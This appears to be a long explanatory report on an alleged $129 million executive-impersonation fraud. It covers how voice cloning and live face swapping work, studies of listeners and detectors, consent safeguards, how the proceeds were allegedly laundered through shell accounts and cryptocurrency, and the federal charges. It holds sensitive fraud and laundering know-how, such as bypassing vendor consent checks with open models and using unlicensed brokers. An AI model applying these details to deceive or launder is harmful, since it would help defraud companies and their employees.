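By July 2024, when the conspiracy allegedly began, copying a voice was cheap and took little skill. That January, an automated call in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told American voters, estimated in the tens of thousands, not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician received $150 for making the recording, using a service that offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The call played everyone the same message. Impersonating a chief executive can be harder, because the impersonator may have to answer questions.

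### From a short recording to a new sentence

A cloning system turns a recording of someone's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the system on many speakers until the list stays roughly the same whatever a person says but changes when the speaker changes. Barrington and colleagues used lists of 192 numbers to find which volunteers sounded alike. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when the numbers in two lists have nearly the same proportions. On average, a volunteer's closest match scored 0.6.

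A voice-cloning system generates new speech that matches the target's vocal characteristics. It has already learned from other speakers how people pronounce words, so it needs a recording of the target only to learn how that person differs from them. Recent systems therefore need only a short sample, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes.

In text-to-speech, someone types a sentence and the system produces it in the target's voice. Many recent systems work somewhat like a chatbot, which writes by predicting one piece of text after another, but they predict short coded units of sound. They base each prediction on the typed text, the numbers that represent the speaker's voice and the units predicted so far. A final stage turns the units into audio.

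In voice conversion, the impostor speaks and the system replaces the sound of his voice with the target's, keeping his words and timing. It also keeps much of his rhythm and intonation, and often his accent. A caller who doesn't talk like the chief executive could therefore give himself away even with a perfect copy of the voice.

### Why delay matters on a live call

Voice conversion suits a conversation because the impostor can answer aloud. With text-to-speech, someone has to type each reply while the employee waits, unless the callers have prepared it or a chatbot writes it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which an automated caller, built from a language model, synthetic speech and a phone connection, got people to reveal sensitive information. In this case, prosecutors allege that members of the group made the calls themselves.

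A voice converter works on short slices of audio and has to receive each slice before changing it. Longer slices usually produce a better voice but a longer delay, and the computer and phone connection add more. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telephone standards, advises keeping the delay in each direction below 150 milliseconds for most conversations. At several hundred milliseconds, people start to talk over each other. This doesn't necessarily expose a fake chief executive, who can blame a bad connection. If he does most of the talking, the employee also has few chances to notice the gaps.

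### Replacing a face on video

Live face replacement works on the same principle as voice conversion. The software finds the impostor's face in each camera frame and draws the target's face over it, matching its position and expression. The meeting program receives the altered picture as if it came from an ordinary webcam. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If the software can't keep up, the picture stutters or the lips fall out of sync with the voice.

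Real-time face swapping was possible before the alleged conspiracy began. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists a 2022 system that does this, and a 2024 system that generates a talking head from audio without needing an actor's face. By September 2025, criminals had started to use live deepfakes in video meetings, according to *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025).

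One good desktop computer is enough. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), researchers ran live face swaps on a single machine with a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a swapped face. The researchers gave each volunteer a false face of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either is what most reliably spoils the effect. An impostor therefore can't pass equally well as every chief executive. (The graphics card went on sale in 2025, so the experiment does not show what a fraudster could have run in the first months of the alleged conspiracy.)

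Edelson reports that Sheetrit flaunted a $200,000 computer. Cloning a voice or swapping a face doesn't require anything like it, and plenty of rich people buy expensive computers, so the computer alone doesn't suggest a link to the deepfakes.

### Whether listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans, each from two recordings, and played clips to 604 people online. They asked 304 of the listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without telling them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical (median) listener answered "same" 83% of the time. That figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the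 clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The clones did even better in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The researchers cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, and British listeners called the clones human almost as often as the real voices. They judged only about 40% of the artificial voices that did not copy anyone to be human. In one experiment, listeners rated the clones as slightly more dominant than the real speakers, which could help someone impersonate a chief executive.

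*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, an online game in which players made 35,532 judgements about whether clips were real or generated by one of 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71% of the artificial clips overall, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily obtain.

| Experiment | Listeners | Artificial voices judged real | Real voices judged real |
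|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% (clones) | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

The gap between the last two columns matters more than either figure alone, because a listener who can't hear any difference will call cloned and real voices real equally often. The gap is 28 percentage points for Barrington's listeners but only four and two for Lavan's. Lavan's team had more speech to clone from, and they removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones, which took away clues that listeners might have used.

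Lavan's team collected the answers for its first experiments on 8 October 2024. The fake chief executive's email reached the New York investment firm the same day, according to *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that quotes the indictment. Cloning good enough to fool strangers in short clips was therefore on sale by the time of the one attempt that reporters have described in detail.

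Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on artificial speech had barely changed, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 73% to 64%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. But some of their real clips came from collections published after 2021, and the drop could also be because those clips were harder to judge. Müller works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

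Only Bhatti and colleagues used scripts based on real types of scam. Their 22 listeners heard 16 openings of scam calls, about tax debts or lottery prizes for example, and correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both the human and AI versions. The result is weak evidence about people in general because the experiment used only two artificial voices and two human speakers, so one stilted human reader could have lowered the score considerably.

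Practice helps a little at best. Müller and Choong told players the right answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from better players playing longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but didn't make them better at telling those voices from real ones.

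### A clip in a study and a call from the boss

The listeners in these four studies heard finished recordings, mostly of strangers. An employee on the phone with a supposed chief executive is in a worse position in most respects.

In discussing their results, Barrington and colleagues note that people who are looking for fakes should catch more of them than people who are trying to follow instructions. Their identity test is probably a better guide to a fraudulent call than the test in which listeners had to spot the AI, because its listeners didn't know that any voice might be artificial. But the comparison was still easier than it would be at work, because the listeners had heard the other clip seconds earlier. An accounts clerk might be comparing the caller with a voice remembered from last year's staff meeting.

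A clerk who knows the voice well has an advantage over a stranger, but perhaps not a large one. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment with the cloned voice of a university professor whom the participants knew. They recognised the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. An ordinary phone line also removes the highest and lowest frequencies of speech, which can hide flaws that might be audible in a clean recording.

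A conversation gives the employee more evidence than a short clip. Barrington and colleagues used clips averaging about five seconds, and their listeners did better with longer ones. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, but their clones came from text-to-speech, which had to generate the hesitations and changes of pace that people produce without thinking. In live conversion, a real person supplies them. The questions may still work because the impostor doesn't know the answers.

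People sometimes pay even when they notice something odd. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls while saying they were suspicious. The Arup employee also had doubts but paid anyway. An employee who thinks the voice sounds slightly wrong has to weigh that impression against the risk of insulting the chief executive.

### Automatic detectors

Software is better than people at spotting artificial speech, at least when the speech is like the material it was trained on. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. It scored above 99% on four of the ten families of speech system but only about 84% on two others, including the chatbot-like kind. The researchers trained it on a mix of public and internal data and took the clips from published collections, but fraudsters can use systems that appear in none of these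 sources.

Detectors perform much worse on deepfakes from outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in 2025, contains real and fake material that circulated on social media and elsewhere online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored roughly half as well on its audio and video as they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts, who can take their time and look beyond the recording.

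Even 94.5% would be too low for screening a company's phone calls. If one call in 10,000 were fake and the detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real ones, it would raise about 550 false alarms for every fake call, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. As Barrington and colleagues point out, most detectors also examine a recording after the call. By then, an employee may have sent the money.

Some researchers have tried to detect fakes using the live call itself. Kohler and colleagues estimate where the face on the screen is looking and compare that with what the caller's own screen should be showing. The method needs video, so it couldn't help an employee who only got a phone call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tests a more familiar idea, asking the caller to perform actions in front of the camera. In the swapped sessions, generating the false face and passing it to the meeting program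 added a delay that a checker might look for. However, the test covered only two face-swapping programs and six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group.

### Consent checks in cloning products

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented to being cloned. Its testers easily used those four to clone voices from publicly available audio. Typically, customers only had to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice. The vendors of the other two products had added obstacles, such as requiring the speaker to read out a statement of consent.

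A spoken consent statement is a better safeguard than a checkbox, because a fraudster who has only an executive's old interviews can't easily produce one. But it protects the executive only if every other convenient cloning tool requires something similar. Müller and Choong included both commercial services and openly published models in their game, and someone who runs an open model on his own computer doesn't have to pass a vendor's consent check.

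Watermarks have the same weakness. A vendor can add an inaudible signal to everything its system generates, and a phone or meeting program could detect it and warn the listener. Barrington and colleagues think this may be useful, but they expect scammers to switch to services that don't add the signal.

Safeguards may be more useful for investigating a crime than for preventing it. A commercial service can keep a customer's account details, payment record and uploaded audio, and investigators could ask for them. If the Soall group used such a service, the service's records might establish how the group made the voices.

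### How much of the alleged success came from AI

The indictment, as ABC News describes it, is no clearer than the US Department of Justice release about how the group allegedly imitated the executives. The allegation is technically plausible for the whole alleged period, more so for voices than for faces, but its plausibility is not evidence that the defendants did it.

Cloning would have been most useful for impersonating many different executives. A talented mimic can learn one voice, as the man in the silicone mask learned Jean-Yves Le Drian's, but not hundreds. With software, a single caller could sound like a different executive every day. Audio to clone is also easy to find for many heads of listed companies, who speak for far longer than four minutes on public calls with investors. Recordings of the head of a private pet food company may be harder to find.

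The rest of the alleged method would have worked without AI. Brinsa writes that the New York email came through an electronic signature service and asked the employee to ring the lawyer about arranging a "compliance call" later that day. In the handwritten lawyer's script, the reply to an employee who asked whether anyone else had signed was that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. This reply praises the employee for being careful while leaving them no colleague they are free to talk to. Brinsa argues that such a line could make checking with a colleague feel like going behind the chief executive's back.

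On the public evidence, the secrecy, the script and the false lawyer probably contributed more to the fraud than the cloned voices did. The Medidata thieves succeeded without a cloned voice, and the group may not have used one in the New York attempt either. Cloning probably mattered most with employees who would not have paid until they had spoken to the boss, but nobody outside the investigation knows how many of them there were. This assessment also relies heavily on the New York attempt, which failed, and the larger thefts may have gone differently.

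The $129 million loss can't be divided neatly between the AI and the script, because an employee might have refused to pay if either the familiar voice or the lawyer had been missing. In that case, it would be equally true to blame the whole loss on either the AI or the script. It would be more useful to know how many victims would have paid if the supposed chief executive had only sent an email.

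Evidence at a trial could help answer that question. Recordings of the calls would be best, because experts could examine the voices and jurors could hear how long the false executive talked and whether he answered questions. Many companies don't record internal calls, so investigators may have to rely on seized computers and accounts. Text-to-speech software could leave a dated record of the typed sentences, which investigators could match against the payments. Live conversion might leave only the program and a copy of the voice, which would show that the group could imitate the executive but not whether it did so on a particular call.

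The employees can testify about what persuaded them. Someone who had signed the agreement and started preparing the payment before the supposed chief executive called probably didn't need the call to be convinced. Their memories deserve some caution, though, because a person who has sent millions of dollars to thieves has good reason to remember the voice as a perfect match.

Prosecutors could also compare targets who received a cloned call with those who got only a message and contact from a lawyer. Comparing all of them would overstate the call's effect, because employees who got one had probably already replied and were more willing to pay anyway. A fairer comparison would be limited to employees who had reached the same stage, such as signing the nondisclosure agreement. If those employees paid about as often without a call as with one, the cloned voice added little.

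## How the money was allegedly laundered

After an employee sent a wire transfer, the group had to move the money before the company discovered the fraud. Prosecutors allege that victims' money went to bank accounts in nine countries and that the conspirators then converted it to cryptocurrency and divided it up. They accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds.

Reports of the indictment don't name the receiving banks or account holders, or give transfer dates or the amount sent to each country, so nobody outside the case can trace one victim's payment from start to finish. The general route is clear, though, and common.

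### Bank accounts in nine countries

According to Bot Mutiny, which follows the prosecutors' release closely, the accounts that allegedly received the money were in nine countries: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. NEWSru.co.il's *В США двух израильтян обвиняют в мошенничестве на $129 млн* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel, lists the same nine. The Jerusalem Post adds that other conspirators, whom prosecutors have not identified, controlled the foreign accounts. If so, some of the people who received the money may still be free.

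Moving money through several accounts, countries or currencies to hide where it came from is called layering. Sending money abroad also gives launderers more time. An American bank can call another American bank and ask it to hold a payment, but a bank in Slovakia has different business hours and is subject to different courts. If the money has already moved to a third country, investigators have to start again there. Having accounts in many places also means that the group doesn't lose everything when one bank becomes suspicious.

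The shared currency makes layering among the five euro countries quick. Since January 2025, banks in the euro area have had to accept instant euro payments, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Since October 2025, they have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a customer sends euros. That check does not cover a dollar wire from an American company, and it would do little to stop a launderer who uses the correct name for the receiving account.

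The alleged scheme may have used American accounts because an employee might find a domestic payment less alarming than a foreign one, and because a wire between two American banks can arrive within minutes. Someone can then forward the money abroad.

### Who supplies the accounts

Money mules are people who receive stolen money for others. Some know what they are doing and take a cut, while others think they have found a job processing payments. An ordinary person's account is poorly suited to receiving $5 million because the bank can see that the customer has never handled anything like that sum. A company account works better, so launderers often use shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no real business.

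The men in the Netanya case allegedly used their own bank accounts. The Algemeiner reported that victims paid into accounts for a new "clearing firm", and that the defendants owned these accounts through fake companies. This method is cheap and avoids the risk of an accomplice stealing the money, but it lets investigators trace the money directly to the thieves.

Using other people's identities is safer for launderers. In an unrelated case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused a Vietnamese man, Le Van Hung, of using the personal information and documents of American residents to open and maintain accounts for laundering. When a bank locked one of the accounts, he allegedly had an accomplice call the bank and pretend to be the account holder to get it unlocked.

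A real, registered company can serve the same purpose. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants diverted businesses' payments to bank accounts, shell entities and cryptocurrency wallets, and passed some of the money through Market Shark LLC, a company registered in New Hampshire. They allegedly conspired to launder more than $3 million.

The receiving bank perhaps has the best chance of stopping the money, because it knows its customer. If a consultancy that opened its account last month receives $4.8 million from a hospital system, the bank can hold the payment and ask what it is for. But the customer can lie. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the chief financial officer of a media company answered banks' questions by passing off criminal proceeds as donations. A launderer working with the Soall group could have shown the bank a forged contract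 for the same sham acquisition that fooled the employee, though there is no report that anyone did.

### A $43 million network in New York

Laundering money can take a lot of organisation, as a separate case suggests. In July 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two people with managing a network that sent at least $43 million to China between 2020 and 2022. According to SC Media's *2 charged in New York for laundering $43 million from investment scams* (2026), the network had more than a dozen members in Queens and Brooklyn, who used about 140 bank accounts in the names of 45 shell companies.

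Law360's *Feds Say NYC Duo Laundered $43M In 'Pig-Butchering' Funds* calls the underlying frauds pig-butchering, the usual name for scams in which fraudsters befriend people online, persuade them to put their savings into a fake investment and keep the money. These frauds did not involve impersonating a chief executive.

The accounts in that network handled an average of about $300,000 each. The Soall group allegedly stole three times that network's total, but it probably used far fewer than the 420 or so accounts this average would imply. Investment scams bring in many payments from individuals, and spreading them across accounts keeps any one account from standing out. The six companies listed in the Soall case lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each, so a few dozen accounts might have been enough if each could pass as belonging to a business that receives such sums.

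If it took more than a dozen people to move $43 million, two men are unlikely to have moved $129 million through nine countries on their own. This fits the allegation that others controlled the accounts.

### Recalling a wire

A company that discovers the fraud quickly can sometimes get its money back. It should first call its own bank, which sends a recall message to the receiving bank. The recall is only a request, and once the receiving bank has credited a customer's account, it will not normally return the money without that customer's consent or a legal order. It can, however, freeze the account while it investigates.

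An American company should also report the transfer to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to hold the money, a procedure the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If the account is abroad, American officials ask for help from that country's financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. The FBI's published criteria for foreign transfers have been that the payment is at least $50,000 and was made within the previous 72 hours.

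In 2024 the team took on about 3,000 cases with $848 million at stake and got banks to freeze $562 million, or 66%, down from 71% in 2023. Both rates overstate the typical victim's chances of getting money back, because they count frozen money that victims do not always recover and leave out cases the team did not take on. Companies and individuals reported losing about $2.8 billion to business email compromise alone in 2024, more than three times what the team tried to freeze.

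Hours matter because a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. A launderer who knows a wire is coming can prepare the next transfer, while the victim may suspect nothing for days. Medidata's staff discovered their mistake two days after paying, and the Arup employee made transfers for about a week. The nondisclosure agreement and the "Lawyer Call" script would have helped the launderers as well as the callers, because an employee who keeps the payment secret also delays any attempt to recall it.

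The largest loss on the prosecutors' list was a British company's. To try to get the money back, the company would normally have first contacted its own bank and the British police. The New York investment firm didn't need to recall its payment because the money never left its account.

### Conversion to cryptocurrency

After the wires arrived, the conspirators allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency to hide its source, then distributed it to the three defendants and others, the Associated Press reported. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the release, they also wanted to conceal who owned and controlled the money.

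Once the money has been converted into cryptocurrency, a bank recall cannot recover it, because the account is empty and the seller, which may be an honest business, has been paid. Whoever holds the private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can send the coins anywhere at any time without a bank's approval. Cryptocurrency is also a convenient way to pay accomplices in several countries.

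An exchange, which swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency, usually asks customers for identity documents. It can also check that an incoming wire comes from the customer's own bank account, ask how a new customer got $3 million, and delay the first withdrawal. If a bank or the police warn it in time, it can freeze coins that the customer has not yet withdrawn. Large buyers often use an over-the-counter broker instead, who sells to them directly at an agreed price. Licensed brokers make similar checks, so a launderer would prefer an unlicensed one.

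Court documents in a separate New York case, reported by Hoodline (2026), allege that one such broker, a man named Cartier, used American shell companies and bank accounts to run an unlicensed over-the-counter exchange. The exchange allegedly converted Tether, a cryptocurrency meant to hold the value of a dollar, into dollars and wired them to shell companies in Colombia. The Soall group allegedly needed the reverse, but a broker whose customers want to sell Tether can use the dollars of customers who want to buy it.

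Reports of the Soall indictment don't say which cryptocurrency the group bought or from whom. *How cryptocurrency is transforming organized crime in Israel* (Mula, 2026) reports that, according to Israeli police, crime groups there increasingly launder money through Bitcoin and Tether, and that the police have had to recruit new cyber investigators in response. The choice of currency affects the chances of recovering the money, because Tether's issuer can freeze coins at a particular address, while nobody can do that with Bitcoin.

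China has banned cryptocurrency trading businesses since 2021, so money sent to the Chinese accounts either left the country before it was converted to cryptocurrency or went through an informal trader.

### What tracing can and cannot do

Most cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Tether, record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the amount, the time and the addresses involved. An address works somewhat like an account number, but the ledger does not give the owner's name.

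Investigators usually start from an address they can connect to the crime, such as the one where an exchange sent the launderer's coins, and follow the transfers from there. They also look for addresses with a common owner. If several Bitcoin addresses contribute to a single payment, for instance, one person probably controls them all. When the coins reach an exchange that verifies its customers' identities, investigators can request identity documents and login records.

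Those records can matter more than the ledger. Fortune (2026) describes a group of friends who stole a man's cryptocurrency and used specialists to launder it through several exchanges. According to prosecutors, one of them forgot to hide his IP address, which identifies an internet connection, when he opened an exchange account to hold nearly $30 million of the stolen cryptocurrency. Investigators linked the address to a house he was renting in Encino, California. The full case involves more than $263 million in thefts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional 12 Defendants Charged in RICO Conspiracy*. Suspects may remain out of reach even after investigators identify them. When prosecutors announced those charges, two of the defendants were still abroad, and investigators believed they were living in Dubai.

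The hardest step to trace may be the purchase of cryptocurrency. Bank statements can show that dollars went to a broker, and the blockchain can show that the broker sent coins to someone, but only the broker's records directly connect the two. Without those records, investigators would have to match amounts and times, which is weaker evidence when the broker has many customers.

Later steps can make the money even harder to trace. A mixer pools coins from many people and pays them out again, which makes it hard to tell whose coins went where. Exchanges also pool customers' coins, so the public trail effectively ends at the deposit unless the exchange hands over its records. Launderers can also swap one cryptocurrency for another, which forces investigators to continue tracing on a different ledger.

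To recover coins they have traced, the authorities still need the private key, or an exchange or issuer that will freeze them. The ledger is permanent, so investigators can study a 2024 transfer just as well in 2027. The arrests may help if police found keys on the men's phones or computers, though nobody has reported that they did.

### What prosecutors allege about Hazan

Edelson reports that prosecutors say Hazan was mainly involved in laundering the proceeds. Greig describes him as "in charge" of it. No report describes a specific account he opened or transfer he made.

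The public evidence against him includes his own alleged boasts that he had laundered money since 1994 and had laundered more than $400 million in three years. According to Bot Mutiny, the release says he also claimed to rank "number one all over the world" among professional launderers. Reports don't say when he made the boasts or to whom.

If the $400 million figure is accurate, the Soall group was not his only customer. Even if he had handled all of its $129 million within those three years, more than $270 million would have come from elsewhere. That would suggest he was a contractor for several gangs rather than a member of one, which would help explain how the group had accounts in so many places. The claim about 1994 is harder to believe, since he was in his early twenties then. Even if a jury doubted every figure, it could still conclude from the boasts that he knew what kind of money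 he was handling.

He was convicted in Manhattan federal court in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, ABC News reported. That crime is not money laundering, so the conviction does not confirm his account of his career. But it does suggest a practical reason to use accounts in other people's names, because a bank that checked his background could have found the conviction.

### What prosecutors allege about Sheetrit

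The public allegations against Sheetrit are much less detailed. Prosecutors accuse him of joining the conspiracy and of laundering the proceeds with Hazan. The Jerusalem Post mentions "other activities" but does not describe them. Reports of the case do not link him to a specific bank account, transfer, cryptocurrency purchase or conversation.

There are also no reports that his marketing company, Over The Top SEO, received or moved the money. His experience in digital marketing is not evidence of laundering, and prosecutors have not publicly explained how he came to work with the other two. They may have much more evidence than they have announced, but at trial they will have to show what he personally did.

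### Whether anyone has recovered the money

Nobody has reported a recovery, seizure or forfeiture in the case. Some of the money may be frozen without public knowledge, because banks rarely announce freezes and investigators have reason to keep quiet while they look for other suspects.

Spanish police made the first arrest, of Soall, in June 2026, about four months after the alleged conspiracy ended. By then it was too late for an ordinary recall of the payments. Apart from any money the victims' banks froze at the time of the alleged fraud, the best remaining hope of recovery is cryptocurrency or property that investigators can link to the defendants and their accomplices.

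In a fraud indictment, federal prosecutors normally give notice that they will seek forfeiture, a court order requiring a convicted defendant to give up the proceeds. If the proceeds are gone, the court can often order the defendant to give up other property of equal value. The notice doesn't mean that the government has found anything to take.

Earlier cases differ in how much money was recovered. Chikli's victims got most of their money back, but for a $215 million email fraud with more than 1,000 victims, BroBible's *$215 Million Email Hacking Scheme Stole Money From Over 1,000 Victims* lists seized assets worth less than 1% of the total, including cashier's cheques, cryptocurrency, cash and three luxury watches.

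## The seven charges and what prosecutors must prove

All three men face the same seven counts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the prosecutors' release, although their alleged roles differed. Soall allegedly spoke to employees, while Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly handled the money. Reports of the indictment name the offences but not the statutes, so the table gives the sections of title 18 of the United States Code that federal prosecutors usually use for those offences. Most of these sections appear in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Omotayo* (2025), an appeal in an email impersonation case that the same Manhattan office prosecuted. The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and federal trial judges in Manhattan must follow its rulings.

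| Offence | Counts | Usual section | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 1349 | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 1343 | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 1028A | 2 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 1956(h) | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 1956(a) | 20 years |

The maximum sentences help identify the charges. Section 1957, a simpler laundering offence that covers moving more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds through a bank, carries a maximum of only 10 years, so the laundering counts almost certainly fall under section 1956. Wire fraud carries up to 30 years if it affects a financial institution. One of the alleged victims is a bank, but the release lists a maximum of 20 years, so prosecutors don't seem to have charged the more serious version.

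### Wire fraud and the agreement to commit it

For wire fraud, the government must prove that a defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property by lying about something important, and that he intended to defraud. It must also prove that someone used an interstate or international communication, such as an email, phone call or bank transfer, to carry out the scheme. The alleged lies are that the chief executive wanted help with a deal and that a real lawyer was handling it. Soall's alleged "Lawyer Call" script would be evidence of intent because it gave instructions for posing as a lawyer.

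Prosecutors don't have to prove that the scheme succeeded. The New York investment firm in Edelson's account lost nothing, but the message to its employee could still support a conviction.

The government also does not have to prove that anyone used AI. Impersonating an executive to obtain money is wire fraud whether the impostor uses a cloned voice, a silicone mask or a forged email. If the trial evidence pointed to a talented mimic instead of software, defence lawyers could object that the evidence differed from the indictment. Courts generally uphold a conviction in that situation unless the difference left the defence unprepared or exposed the defendant to a second prosecution for the same crime.

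To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that there was an agreement to commit the fraud and that the defendant knew its aim and joined it intentionally. Section 1349 doesn't require proof that anyone acted on the agreement. This count may be the most important one for Hazan and Sheetrit, because someone who only launders money after a fraud, without having agreed to help with it, is guilty of laundering but not of conspiring to commit wire fraud. Hazan's alleged boasts suggest that he had other customers, so his lawyers could argue that he sold the group a service without joining the conspiracy.

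Temitope Omotayo's case shows how prosecutors might answer. According to the Second Circuit, he never dealt with the victim companies. He told the people who controlled the bank accounts when to expect a payment and how to divide it, and he took 5% of each transfer. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit wire fraud, and on appeal he conceded that the evidence was sufficient. Someone in Hazan and Sheetrit's group must have supplied account numbers before employees paid. If either man did, a jury could reasonably infer that he knew about the fraud and meant to help it.

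### Laundering the proceeds

The usual charge under section 1956 requires a financial transaction with the proceeds of a listed crime, such as wire fraud. The defendant must have known that the money came from some felony, though not necessarily which one, and that the transaction was designed at least partly to disguise the money. Prosecutors say, in words that closely follow the statute, that the group bought cryptocurrency to conceal the money's source, ownership and control.

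The two laundering counts probably concern what happened after the employee's wire transfer, such as a transfer out of the first account or a purchase of cryptocurrency. The employee's transfer would not normally count as this kind of laundering, because the money isn't proceeds of the fraud until the fraudsters have it.

Moving money secretly isn't always enough to prove laundering. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court reversed the laundering conviction of a man who had hidden about $81,000 in a car bound for Mexico, because hiding the cash during the trip did not prove that the purpose of the trip was to disguise where the money came from or who owned it. Defence lawyers could similarly argue that the group used cryptocurrency to pay people in several countries quickly. Prosecutors could answer that argument better if they had evidence of transfers with no apparent purpose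 other than disguise, such as coins that passed through a string of addresses and came back to the same person.

An agreement to do this is enough for the laundering conspiracy charge. To use Hazan's alleged boasts as evidence of what he knew, prosecutors would first have to prove that he made them.

### Is a cloned voice a "means of identification"?

A person commits aggravated identity theft by knowingly transferring, possessing or using another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority during and in relation to certain other felonies, including wire fraud. Section 1028(d)(7) defines a means of identification as any name or number that can identify a specific individual, alone or together with other information. Its examples include a date of birth, a fingerprint and a "voice print".

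A voice print ordinarily means a set of measurements used to recognise a speaker. The numbers that a cloning system extracts from a recording are quite close to that. The speech it generates is a harder case because an employee hears sound rather than measurements, though prosecutors could argue that a convincing copy identifies the executive just as well. The Second Circuit calls the definition of "means of identification" broad, and Bloomberg Law's *Identity Theft Charges in ATM Skimming Scam Affirmed on Appeal* (2025) reports that the court counted stolen PINs and debit card numbers. Whether it would include synthetic speech seems to be an open question.

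Prosecutors can probably avoid that question by relying on the executive's name. The group allegedly sent messages in the chief executive's name before any call, and a name is the clearest example in the definition. Someone who typed the same name without using AI would have committed the same offence.

The name must belong to a real person, and under *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) the defendant must have known that it did. This is easy to show for a chief executive the group chose to imitate. For the lawyers, prosecutors would have to show that the group used real names rather than invented ones. The US Attorney's remark that the men impersonated "real people" suggests the government thinks it can show this for at least some of them. Reports don't say whose identities the two counts concern.

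### The *Dubin* test

Until 2023, prosecutors could add this charge to many frauds in which someone's name merely appeared on the paperwork. David Dubin had overbilled Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by exaggerating the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient. A jury convicted him of identity theft as well as fraud because the bill carried the patient's real name and Medicaid number. In *Dubin v. United States*, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the identity theft conviction, holding that the use of the identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. Dubin had lied about who provided the service and how qualified that person was, but not about who the patient was.

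The alleged calls fit the test much better. The employee was deceived about who was asking for the money, and a stranger making the same request without the chief executive's name would probably have failed. In *Aggravated Identity Theft*, a review of the rulings since *Dubin*, Abramowitz and Sack (2026) find that appeals courts have read the test narrowly but have upheld convictions where the deception was about identity. One court upheld a conviction because the defendant had forged signatures to deceive investors. In another case, the court upheld the conviction of a defendant who had misused patients' identities to refill prescriptions but overturned that of a co-defendant who had lied about whether prescriptions were medically necessary.

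The Second Circuit has drawn the same distinction. According to the legal research site Casemine, the court upheld the conviction of a man named Saaed because his deception concerned "who" was involved. He had used his girlfriend's identity for an application without her consent.

In Omotayo's case, by contrast, the Second Circuit overturned the identity theft conviction. He had sent an accomplice two fake invoices bearing the name of a real employee of a Canadian company, in case a bank asked about a $24,354 transfer. Nobody showed the invoices to a bank, and the judges ruled two to one that they were not at the crux of the fraud. Prosecutors had not based the charge on the gang's more obvious impersonations, such as the emails in a company president's name that persuaded the controller of a Midwestern manufacturer to send $176,260. Those emails are much closer to what prosecutors now allege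 against Soall.

A count based on a lawyer's identity might be weaker than one based on a chief executive's. The employee had probably never heard of the lawyer, so an invented name might have worked nearly as well. Defence lawyers could argue that the real name made the story only slightly more believable, the same problem prosecutors had with Omotayo's invoices. Prosecutors could reply that the employee was told to trust a particular lawyer and might have looked him up, so the outcome could depend on whether anyone did.

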